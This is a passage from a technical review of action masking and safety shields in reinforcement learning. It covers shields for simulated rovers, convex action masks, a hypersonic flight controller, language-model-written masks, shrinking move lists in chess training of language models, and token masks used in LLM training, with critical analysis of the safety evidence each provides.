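In the abstract, Carr and colleagues write that agents "remain safe" after initial training with a shield. They are more accurate in the main text, where they acknowledge that removing the shield gradually doesn't prevent violations completely. The 27 violations during training also matter, because they would be 27 accidents if the avoid-states were collisions with people.

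### When the shield costs reward

In Refuel, a rover has to cross a grid without running out of energy. It can recharge at certain stations, but its movements are uncertain and it has only noisy information about its position and battery. When the rover is about to stray too far from a station, the shield makes it turn back and recharge. The rover may need several attempts to cross the grid.

The shield is a disadvantage when episodes are very short. With a limit of 13 steps, the shielded rover never reached the goal. The unshielded rover risked running out of energy and reached the goal in many but not all episodes. With longer episodes the difference faded, because the shielded rover had time to keep trying until its movements happened to go well.

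Whether the shield is flawed depends on what happens when the battery runs out. If an expensive rover would be stranded on another planet, avoiding that risk may be worth losing the reward. If someone can walk over and change the battery, the shield provides little benefit and stops the rover from completing its task.

The score isn't enough to determine this, because a stranded rover scores the same as one that is safe but late. The rover earns 10 points for reaching the goal, and an empty battery ends the episode without deducting any points.

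### From safety constraint to training aid

Carr and colleagues suggest removing the shield when it is too conservative, for example when entering some avoid-states is "unfortunate but not safety-critical". This is sensible, but it changes the kind of rule the shield enforces. They define their problem as finding a policy with the highest reward while every policy used in training, including the last one, satisfies the specification. Once the shield is off and the agent may enter avoid-states, the last policy no longer has to satisfy it.

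The rule has become a policy restriction that helps the agent early in training, and the designer drops it when it starts to reduce the agent's reward. This is legitimate if a violation is only unfortunate, but the designer needs evidence about what happens in the avoid-states, such as the cost of recovering a rover with an empty battery.

Carr and colleagues mention another reason to remove the shield, that the trained network is easier to analyse without it. If the analysis proves that the network never takes an action the shield would block, the designer can remove the shield and the safety constraint will still hold.

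Another limitation of gradual removal is that it teaches the agent to avoid only the violations that reduce its reward. In four of the six tasks, the agent loses points for a violation, and in Refuel a violation ends the episode before the rover can earn any. Collisions don't affect the delivery robot's reward, so if its designer gradually removed a shield that blocks the courtyard, the robot would learn to take the shortcut.

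A penalty for collisions doesn't guarantee safe behaviour either, because risking a collision can still maximise expected reward. In Obstacle, where hitting a trap carries a 1,000-point penalty, one unshielded agent estimated the value of moving south at 784, compared with 733 for west, its next-best option. Although it was uncertain which square the agent was on, it moved south twice and hit a trap.

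### What an unshielded agent would have to show

If violations are dangerous, the strongest evidence would be a proof that the agent satisfies the original specification without the shield. REINFORCE policies usually give every available action a nonzero probability. Such a policy can't satisfy a rule that requires the probability of disaster to be exactly zero, unless the designer removes the unsafe actions again or makes the agent always choose its highest-scoring action. The second option still needs a proof that that action is safe in every situation the agent can reach.

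Testing can only support a weaker claim. As a rule of thumb, if n independent test episodes produce no violations, we can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 violation-free episodes under conditions that match real use. Carr and colleagues' agent, whose shield was gradually switched off, averaged five violations in 5,000 episodes across six tasks. That average could also come from 30 violations in one task and none in the others.

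A designer can collect some of this evidence safely by leaving a post-posed shield on and counting its corrections. Given the same random events, a shielded run and an unshielded run are identical until the first correction. So if the shield's model and specification are right, the chance of a violation without the shield can't exceed the chance of at least one correction with it. The chance of a correction can't exceed the average number of corrections per episode.

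This figure varied widely in Markgraf and colleagues' results. Their pendulum agent averaged 0.01 corrections per episode, which suggests that at most about 1% of its episodes would contain a violation without the filter. This estimate is rough because they tested each trained agent in only ten episodes. The drone agent needed 194 corrections per episode, so its results don't suggest that it could fly safely without the filter.

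Penalising corrections sometimes makes an agent less dependent on the filter. With the strongest penalty Markgraf and colleagues tried, the drone's corrections fell from 194 to 46 per episode, and its return improved. The energy controller no longer needed corrections, but its return fell from −16.1 to −20.9. On the navigation task, where the fastest path runs close to the obstacles, corrections rose from 84 to 97 and the return got worse.

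With a preemptive shield, the agent never chooses a blocked action, so there are no corrections to count. The designer can instead calculate the total probability the network would assign to blocked actions without the shield. If this is 0.0001 at each step of a 100-step episode, the chance of choosing at least one blocked action during the episode is at most 1%.

A designer can relax one rule without removing the whole shield. In Refuel, a collision may be dangerous while an empty battery is only a nuisance. The designer could take the empty battery off the list of states to avoid and compute a new shield (the original took six seconds to compute). The rover could then risk running out of battery when time is short, but the new shield would still prevent it from hitting the obstacle.

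## Masks that mix physical limits, safety rules and task hints

A designer who wants to relax one rule has to know which rule blocked each action. Many masks don't record this, because they combine several rules into one set of allowed actions. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) calls the allowed actions "relevant" and excludes any action that is physically impossible, forbidden by a formal specification, or plainly counterproductive.

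For the delivery robot, unloading an empty compartment is impossible, taking the shortcut is forbidden and wandering is counterproductive. One mask can remove all three actions, but the consequences of a mistake depend on the reason for masking the action.

| Reason for blocking an action | If the mask fails to block it | If the mask blocks a good action for this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Physically impossible | The command does nothing and wastes a step | The robot loses something it could have done |
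| Forbidden by a specification | The robot may hit someone | The robot gives up reward, but nobody gets hurt |
| Counterproductive | The robot wastes trials until it learns better | The robot may never find the best route |

When in doubt, the designer should therefore block an action that may be dangerous but keep one that may only waste time.

Mixing the reasons for a mask causes particular trouble with continuous actions such as speed, where the mask is a range or a shape instead of a list. Suppose the delivery robot's motor can reach 3 metres per second, a safety rule limits it to 2, and the designer believes that speeds below 1 waste time. The mask therefore allows speeds from 1 to 2. If driving slowly turns out to be useful, the designer should extend the range down to 0. But the range alone doesn't show which end is the safety limit, and widening it by 0.5 at both ends would let the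 robot drive at 2.5, above that limit.

Stolz and colleagues note that masks for discrete actions can be sorted by purpose. Some use task knowledge to remove useless actions, such as harvesting before there is anything to harvest, and others keep only safe actions. Stolz and colleagues also state the purpose of each of their own masks, but their methods need only the shape of the relevant set.

### Three ways to keep an action inside a shape

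Earlier continuous masks limited each part of an action to its own interval. This works badly when the parts depend on each other. For example, a two-rotor drone's climb depends on the sum of the rotors' thrusts, and its turning depends on the difference. Stolz and colleagues therefore let the mask be any convex set, meaning a shape without dents or holes, as long as they can compute its centre and boundary.

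Their *ray mask* draws a line from the centre c of the relevant set through the agent's chosen action a, and moves the action along that line:

a_r = c + (λ_r / λ) (a − c).

Here λ is the distance from c to the edge of the full action space in the direction of a, and λ_r is the distance to the edge of the relevant set in the same direction. An action at the edge of the full space therefore maps to the edge of the relevant set, and an action halfway from c to the first edge maps to the point halfway from c to the second.

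Suppose a robot has two motors that each accept commands from −1 to 1, and its battery requires the squares of the two commands to add up to at most 1. The full action space is a square, and the relevant set, which contains the commands the battery allows, is a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0).

| Agent's command | λ | λ_r | Command carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 | (0.71, 0.71) |
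| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.25 | 1 | (0.48, 0.64) |

The last command already met the limit, but the mask shrinks it anyway. The robot can still carry out (0.6, 0.8) if the agent chooses (0.75, 1). Each permitted command corresponds to exactly one choice by the agent, whereas a filter that moves unsafe actions to the nearest safe one can turn different choices into the same command. Stolz and colleagues also prove that the ray mask leaves the formula for the policy gradient unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether the designer treats the mask as part of the policy or the environment.

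The *generator mask* requires the relevant set to be a zonotope, a symmetric shape with flat sides that results from adding line segments together. The agent chooses how far to go along each segment, from −1 to 1, and the mask computes

a_r = c + G a,

where the columns of G are the segments. For example, the segments (0.4, 0), (0, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.2) form a hexagon that fits inside the battery's circle. The agent now picks three numbers to control two motors. The choice (1, 0, 0) gives the command (0.4, 0), and so does (0.5, −0.5, 1), so this mask can map several choices to the same command.

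The *distributional mask* sets the probability of irrelevant actions to zero and rescales the rest, as an ordinary mask does for discrete actions. For continuous actions, the rescaled distribution has no simple formula, so the method samples each action with a random walk inside the set of relevant actions. It also ignores part of the policy gradient because that part is too hard to compute.

### Safe sets judged by reward

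Stolz and colleagues tested the masks on four simulated tasks.

| Task | What the mask prevents | Average share of actions that are relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker: reach a goal in a plane | Hitting an obstacle or the outer boundary | 70% |
| 2D drone: stabilise | Leaving a set of states in which the drone can always remain | 28% |
| 3D drone: stabilise | The same | 25% |
| Walker2D: make a two-legged robot walk | Exceeding a limit on total power | About 8% |

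They compared the masks with plain PPO and with a replacement method, which swaps each irrelevant action for a random relevant one. The table shows average returns after training, with ten runs per method.

| Method | Seeker | 2D drone | 3D drone | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1.2 |
| Replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
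| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | Not tested |

All the masks did better than plain PPO, but replacement did about as well as masking on the two drone tasks. The evidence that masking is better than replacement therefore comes from the other two tasks.

In the first three tasks, the relevant set is a safe set, but the main results are about reward and speed of convergence, the usual evidence for a policy restriction. The only direct comparison of collisions is a picture of ten sample runs per method in Seeker, where plain PPO still hits the obstacle and the masked agents reach the goal safely. The limited collision evidence matters less than it might, because the case for safety depends on how the researchers computed the sets, which they explain in detail.

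The computation also errs on the side of safety. In Seeker, the mask blocks any step across a straight line that touches the obstacle at the point nearest the agent, including some steps that would pass harmlessly beside the obstacle. Blocking these harmless steps is reasonable for a safety constraint, but a designer who wanted only faster learning would have no reason to do it.

The purpose of the Walker2D mask is less clear. Stolz and colleagues justify its power limit with the example of a battery whose maximum output "should not be exceeded in practice". The limit is physical if the battery can't deliver more power, but it is a safety rule if the battery can deliver more and might overheat.

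Plain PPO did so badly on this task because exceeding the power limit ended the episode, and more than 92% of possible actions exceed it. In an additional test without this rule, plain PPO earned 2,178 on average, slightly more than the ray mask's 1,942, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference may be chance. Only 0.05% of the unrestricted agent's actions stayed within the limit. That makes the agent useless if the limit is real, but if the designer had added the limit only to help the robot learn, the same result would be a reason to drop it.

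Masked agents learned from fewer steps, but their training took longer. In Seeker, training took under 3 minutes with plain PPO, 42 minutes with the generator mask and 52 with the ray mask, mostly because the program had to compute the safe set at every step. On Walker2D, the distributional mask would have needed about 60 hours, compared with 21 minutes for plain PPO, so Stolz and colleagues left it out. They consider the extra computation often acceptable if the set guarantees safety. If the set only speeds up learning, the extra computation could cancel out the benefit, at least in a fast simulator.

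### Two sets instead of one

The hypersonic flight controller mentioned earlier handles safety separately from smooth control. Hossein Rastgoftar designed it and, in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, tests it on a simulated aircraft that flies at more than five times the speed of sound. The agent chooses among 20 commands, each combining one of five angles of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) with one of four throttle settings. Hard limits apply to air pressure, structural load, heating and speed.

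Let S(s) be the set of commands judged safe in state s. The controller works as follows:

1. Before training, a program divides the possible flight states into about 10,000 cells. It removes every cell in which no command keeps the aircraft within the hard limits and leads to a remaining cell, and repeats this until nothing changes. The commands that pass this test form S(s).
2. During flight, the controller searches S(s) for commands one setting away from the last one. If the last command was 8 degrees at half throttle, it looks at 5 and 12 degrees at half throttle, and at 8 degrees with a quarter or three quarters of full throttle. If none of these is safe, it widens the search, and if it still finds nothing within a maximum distance, it uses all of S(s).
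3. The agent picks from the commands found, usually the one with the highest estimated value.
4. It then updates its estimate for that command towards r + γ max Q(s′, b), where b ranges over every safe command in the next state, S(s′), near or far.

The safety argument does not depend on the smaller set of nearby commands. If every command in S(s) is safe, so is every command in any subset of S(s). The designer can therefore widen the search in step 2, or drop it, without repeating the analysis in step 1.

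Keeping the sets separate also lets the controller drop the smoothness rule in an emergency. Suppose the last command was 15 degrees at full throttle, and the only safe command now is 3 degrees at a quarter throttle. A single mask that required commands to be both safe and close to the last one would exclude every command, whereas this controller takes the safe one. A different remedy is needed when the safety mask itself leaves no actions. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* describes a driving system that switches to adaptive cruise control when no lane change is safe.

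Suppose the best safe command in the next state is worth 10 but is far from the current one, and the best nearby command is worth 6. Step 4 uses 10 in the update, so if the designer later drops the smaller set, the estimates already take the better command into account. This requires the agent to have tried that command often enough, which it can do when it reaches the state with a last command close to it. While the smaller set is in force, the estimate may be too high, because the aircraft can't make the jump. A designer who intended to keep the smoothness rule forever would do better to include the last command in the state and use 6.

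The smaller set exists to make control smooth, not to speed up learning, so it isn't quite a policy restriction. It resembles the style rules for walking robots, and the designer can relax it in the same way. Some pressure towards smoothness would remain, because the reward also penalizes abrupt changes.

The separation has a flaw. By the formal definition, S(s) depends only on the hard limits, but Rastgoftar writes that the simulation program also removes states from which the aircraft can't reach a designated goal. A safe state could fail that test, so the safe set may contain a task requirement. "Unsafe" here also covers any state outside a box around the desired altitude, speed and flight angle, even though the aircraft can leave that box without breaking a hard limit.

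The evidence for safety is also limited. The program checks each command at only one point per cell, so a command that is safe there might break a limit elsewhere in the cell. The published flight, a simulated recovery from outside the box, broke no hard limits. The paper does not compare the controller with one that lacks the smaller set, so the benefit for smoothness is untested.

### Masks from experts

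Experts often supply several kinds of rule at once. Stappert and colleagues put them in separate masks for a car paint shop, where an agent uses a set of parking lanes to reorder cars so that the shop changes colour less often. One mask blocks impossible moves, such as taking a car from an empty lane. Two others enforce moves that the researchers describe as provably optimal, such as releasing a car that matches the current colour. The last makes the agent store a car behind one of the same colour, a sensible rule that has not been proven optimal.

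*Solving the Paint Shop Problem with Flexible Management of Multi-Lane Buffers* (2025) combines its masks in order of priority. The mask for impossible moves always applies. The storage rule has the lowest priority and applies only when neither of the optimal moves is available, so a mistake in it can't override a better-supported rule. With the largest set of lanes, an agent with all the masks needed about half as many colour changes as one with none, but with the smallest set the masks made almost no difference. The paper also lists limiting the agent to valid, provably optimal and heuristic actions as separate aims of a mask.

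*Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization* (September 2026) describes agents that decide where to send hospital patients. A mask blocks any transfer that violates triage guidelines for critical care or has no clinical precedent, leaving only transfers the paper calls "valid". It draws on MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records.

Sending a severely ill patient to a ward without resuscitation equipment is dangerous, and the guidelines are evidence for blocking it. A lack of precedent is weaker evidence, because doctors may have avoided a transfer as harmful or the ward may simply be new. The hospital could use two sets, as the flight controller does. The outer set would contain every transfer the guidelines allow, and the inner set only those with a precedent. Clinicians could then review an unprecedented transfer and add it to the inner set without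 weakening the guidelines.

### Masks from language models

Language models can write masks quickly, and in the examples from 2025 and 2026 they mostly supply task hints. The methods differ more in who checks these hints than in what the models supply.

In *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5 divide tasks into steps and write a reward and two masks for each step. To open a door, for instance, the agent may only turn or move forward until it is close to the door, and then may only turn or operate the door. The program Z3 checked the logic against a model of the environment and found, for example, that ChatGPT-5's test for an open door failed when the agent stood in the doorway and hid the door from view. ChatGPT-5 then corrected the test.

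Z3 checks when a step counts as complete and when the agent counts as close to an object, but the specifications don't cover which actions each mask allows. If ChatGPT-5 had left "forward" out of the first mask, the formulas could still have passed, although the agent could never have walked to the door. Training would soon reveal such a mistake in a task hint, but it might not reveal a dangerous action that the mask wrongly allowed.

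The masks helped most on a four-step task, where the success rate reached at least 80%, compared with at most 70% without them. On one robot-gripper task, the agent sometimes did better without masks, though the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. Potteiger and colleagues acknowledge that a mask can keep the agent from finding a better solution.

In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the language model DeepSeek-V3 lists the actions relevant to each goal in Craftax-Classic. For making a stone pickaxe, these are the four movements and the crafting action. The mask allows any action relevant to at least one current goal. It doesn't keep the character out of lava, since walking is relevant to most goals. The paper reports no check of the masks themselves.

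Qi and colleagues limit how long the masks apply instead of checking them. Each blocked action becomes available again with probability ξ, which starts at 1, falls to 0 by 40% of training, and returns to 1 by 80%. The mask is therefore off at the start, strict in the middle and off for the last fifth. The table shows scores based on success rates across the game's 22 achievements.

| Mask | After 5 million steps | After 10 million steps |
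|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 40.0% |
| Permanent | 34.2% | 38.5% |
| Relaxed over time | 33.8% | 43.9% |

The permanent mask helped at first, but by the end it did slightly worse than no mask. A misspecified restriction would produce this pattern, though the final gap of 1.5 points is within the variation between runs.

Fading out a mask doesn't always undo its effects. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), an agent learned to defend a simulated computer network while a language-model mask was gradually removed. The agent learned faster at first, but became so confident in a single action that it had trouble improving on the language model's advice. The training also used an additional loss term, so the mask may not be the only cause.

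In *CAMEL* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 wrote short programs to control simulated walking robots, and the mask allowed only commands close to the program's output. If the program set a joint to 0.5, the agent could choose any value from 0.2 to 0.8. Human reviewers watched videos of five candidate programs for each robot and picked one. For a one-legged hopping robot, they chose a program that scored 408 over one that scored 1,007, because a robot can score about 1,000 by standing still. The reviewers judged whether the robot was likely to learn to move well, not whether it might hurt someone.

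The researchers argue that strict masks such as those of Stolz and colleagues don't suit knowledge that merely suggests an action is poor. Their own mask applies less and less often and disappears after the first 20% of training. To test the effect of worthless advice, they replaced it with random masks. The agent still reached nearly the same return as one trained without a mask, while an agent under permanent random masks learned no effective strategy. The agent with permanent masks also wasn't told the current limits, so fading may not explain the whole difference. But the result supports using unreliable advice as a temporary hint. It doesn't support using an unreliable safety mask, since the agent recovers by trying the actions that the mask used to block.

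## A mask that steers exploration in language-model training

A mask can also restrict a language model. In *VAM* ("verbalized action masking"), published in February 2026, researchers trained language models to play chess and put the mask in the prompt as a list of the moves the model may currently choose. The list is meant to make the model try different moves, so it is a policy restriction. Yet the paper calls any choice outside the list a "constraint violation", even when the move is legal and good.

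The models learn through GRPO, which scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same prompt. If a model picks the same move in all eight answers, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. The researchers prevent this by shortening the list of moves the model can choose from.

### The list as part of the state

In most of the earlier examples, the allowed actions depend only on the state s. Here the list M can change while the chess position s stays the same, so the formal model treats the pair (s, M) as the state. The reward for a move a is

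R(s, a) if a is in M, and −P if it is not,

where P is a fixed penalty. A move outside M also ends the attempt. After a move inside M, the environment changes as usual, and a separate rule can update the list.

Ending the attempt makes no difference in the chess training, because each attempt consists of one answer with one move. In a longer task, the agent would also lose all the reward it could have earned later.

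### How the list changes

The chess engine Stockfish scores every legal move by the probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw. Training on a position then works as follows:

1. The list normally starts with all legal moves.
2. The model answers the prompt eight times.
3. If one of the answers is the engine's best move, the procedure stops.
4. Otherwise, the program removes every listed move that the model chose and asks again, for up to four rounds in total.

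The answers from each round form a separate GRPO group, and the model learns from all of them.

Suppose a position has 20 legal moves. The model picks one move 81% of the time and each of the others, including the best, 1% of the time. Eight answers include the best move about 8% of the time. If the program removes the move picked 81% of the time and the model spreads its choices evenly over the other 19, the chance rises to 35%.

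The move that the engine scores highest always stays on the list, because the procedure stops as soon as the model chooses it. This guarantee is possible only because the best move is known in advance. The researchers acknowledge that tasks without a complete list of actions or a reliable way to score them would need approximate substitutes.

The mask can still rule out good moves. Suppose the best move scores 0.90 and the model tends to pick one that scores 0.88. The model earns 0.88 for that move in the first round but is penalized for it in the second, even though the board has not changed.

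The prompt also misleads the model about why the list exists, describing the allowed moves as a shortlist of the "most relevant, often-promising candidates". After the first round, the list is just the moves the model hasn't tried yet, and it may not include the second-best move on the board.

### Why a penalty is not a hard mask

A hard mask makes a forbidden action impossible. Language-model developers can do this with constrained decoding, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes as blocking any token (a word or piece of a word) that would break a required format. With a list in the prompt instead, the model can still write any move, and a program checks it afterwards. *VAM* uses this second approach so that every answer comes from the model's own unaltered probabilities.

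Models sometimes choose actions that are not on such lists. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), language-model agents did simulated household tasks, and every prompt listed the currently admissible actions. In the final tests, 11.8% of their turns contained a correctly formatted action that was not on the list. The episode continued after such a mistake, but the agent had used up one of its 50 turns.

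*VAM* describes a finite penalty as a soft constraint that becomes a hard mask only as the penalty grows without limit, when the best policy gives zero probability to moves outside the list. But training with a huge penalty doesn't necessarily produce that policy, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which largely cancels the size of the penalty.

Suppose four of the eight answers are listed moves worth 0.6, three are listed moves worth 0.4, and one is outside the list. The table shows the scores that GRPO would use for training.

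| Penalty | Moves worth 0.6 | Moves worth 0.4 | Move outside the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.54 | +0.15 | −2.60 |
| 10 | +0.40 | +0.34 | −2.64 |
| 100 | +0.38 | +0.37 | −2.65 |

Making the penalty 100 times larger barely increases the pressure to stay on the list, but it almost erases the difference between better and worse moves. If all eight answers are outside the list, they earn the same penalty, so the model gets no signal to change. The paper doesn't give the size of the penalty.

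### Better chess or better obedience?

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which have about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. One source of training data was a fixed set of 100,000 positions, used once, in batches of 128. The other was a stream of positions from games against a weak version of Stockfish.

The main comparison was with GRPO without the shrinking list. The researchers tried three rewards for this baseline: the expected score, the probability of winning, and the move's rank among the legal moves. The expected score worked best. They also trained a supervised baseline on the models' own correct answers, which they collected by sampling eight answers per position. The models were weak at the start, and only 5.7% of the smaller model's answers and 8.9% of the larger model's matched the solution.

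On 10,000 new puzzles, both models were more accurate when trained with the shrinking list than with ordinary GRPO, and the smaller model trained with the list beat the larger one trained without it. Pruning can use up to 32 answers on one position, compared with 8 for ordinary GRPO, but the researchers report that both methods had the same sampling budget in this comparison.

The models also played full games against Stockfish at its lowest skill level, usually 50 games at each of two search depths. A stronger Stockfish setting measured, in hundredths of a pawn, how much each move worsened the model's position. The models trained with the shrinking list lost less per move than the baselines.

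The shrinking list may not explain all of this second gain. For the full-game comparison, these models trained on positions from games, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the GRPO baseline did too. In a separate comparison, models trained on such positions played better full games than models trained on the fixed set, but were less accurate on puzzles.

Both tests are mainly evidence about chess. Each test puzzle comes with all its legal moves rather than a shorter list, so the model probably had to choose among all of them. Some of the improvement could come from fewer illegal or badly formatted answers, which count as failures. In the full games, the model gets up to three attempts at a legal move, so occasional mistakes like these matter less.

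Neither test measures how well the models follow a restricted list. The researchers could measure this by giving the model new positions, leaving its most likely legal move off the list, and counting how often it still plays that move. They suggest compliance with the mask as an evaluation metric but report no compliance rate. The training results are indirect evidence of some compliance, since a model that kept repeating removed moves would have gained little from the later rounds.

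Better scores also don't show that the models know the rules of chess, because the prompts always list the legal moves. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), whose training set-up *VAM* largely follows, found that models learned nothing meaningful without this list. With it, puzzle accuracy levelled off at 25% to 30%. In a separate test, none of six untrained models could correctly work out a position after one to five moves.

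A list of moves can give away part of the answer. Hwang and colleagues used standard chess notation, which marks checkmate with a # sign, so a model could sometimes find the winning move without understanding the position. *VAM* instead uses a notation that gives only the starting and destination squares.

Testing a model with and without the list would help separate skill from reliance on the list. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) uses both conditions for household tasks. One prompt lists the currently possible actions, while the other gives only general forms, such as opening or closing a receptacle.

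### Obeying a list is different from obeying a safety rule

Even a perfect compliance rate in chess would be weak evidence that a model obeys safety constraints. In this training, a move outside the list always earns a penalty and the best move is always on the list, so the model earns the most reward by obeying the list. But a safety constraint may require the agent to give up reward, as the delivery robot does when it takes the long route. The chess program also detects every violation immediately, whereas a robot could cross the courtyard many times before anyone noticed.

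An exploration list can require dangerous behaviour. Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot and learns with the same shrinking list. The reward does not account for collisions, so the program treats the shortcut as the best action. If the model's first eight answers are all "long route" or "wander", the program removes both, and the next list contains only the shortcut. To avoid the penalty, the model must then send the robot across the courtyard, because choosing the long route again counts as a "constraint violation".

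Practice following lists might still make a model better at following other instructions, including safety rules. To test this, researchers would have to give the model a prohibition unlike those in training, make the forbidden action more rewarding, and remove the automatic penalty. The designer of a real system would also need to keep the safety constraint outside the pruning procedure.

### Hard masks on tokens

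Other researchers restrict the tokens a language model may use, again for reasons unrelated to harm. An early example is *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), which uses an older copy of the model to mask "irrelevant language".

*Reinforcement Learning with Promising Tokens for Large Language Models* (Pang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a hard mask to make learning faster and more stable. At each step, the model can choose only among its four most probable tokens, out of a vocabulary that typically exceeds 50,000. The same mask applies when the model generates an answer and when the algorithm updates the model. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant that skips groups in which every answer earns the same reward.

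| Test | GRPO | GRPO with mask | DAPO | DAPO with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-17k | 34.7% | 38.3% | 36.4% | 39.7% |
| AIME-24 | 20.0% | 23.3% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| AIME-25 | 19.3% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 20.7% |
| OpenR1-Code | 40.2% | 40.9% | 39.9% | 39.0% |
| Average of all six tests | 36.2% | 37.9% | 36.4% | 37.3% |

The mask clearly helped on Math-17k, but the other results in the table are mixed. Each AIME test is a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so small differences in AIME scores mean little.

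Pang and colleagues first argue that such a mask doesn't limit performance, because likely tokens cover almost all of a correct solution. For Qwen3-8B, the top four cover 95.3% of the tokens in reference solutions to school maths problems. But one missing token is enough to block a particular solution. If each token independently had a 95.3% chance of being allowed, the mask would allow a complete 100-token solution less than 1% of the time. The model can often word the solution differently, and 99.9% of the tokens in its own correct answers were among its top four. The 99.9% figure offers limited reassurance, because a model's own answers consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability. Pang and colleagues later acknowledge that the mask may exclude tokens needed for complex reasoning, which would make it a misspecified restriction.

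*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes its mask in safety terms, such as "safe action sets" and "constrained policies", but "safe" here means numerically stable. Developers usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and train the model with another, built for precision. The two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the relative error can be much larger for unlikely tokens. These errors add up over a long answer and can make training collapse.

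The mask keeps a token only if its probability is at least about 0.0000023 times that of the most likely token. In tests on Qwen3-14B-Base with mathematics problems and answers of up to 16,384 tokens, training without a correction for the mismatch soon collapsed, but training with the mask stayed stable. Combining the mask with another correction method raised the AIME-25 score to 26.55% above the uncorrected run's best.

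*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a similar practice in training a large commercial model. The developers exclude very unlikely tokens when the model generates answers, then apply the same mask during the update. They report that this keeps the model's language consistent, but give no separate figures for its effect.

Li and colleagues' safe set includes tokens the model is likely to produce, regardless of what the answer says. It therefore includes the tokens of dangerous instructions if the model is likely to give them, and may exclude a harmless but very unusual word.
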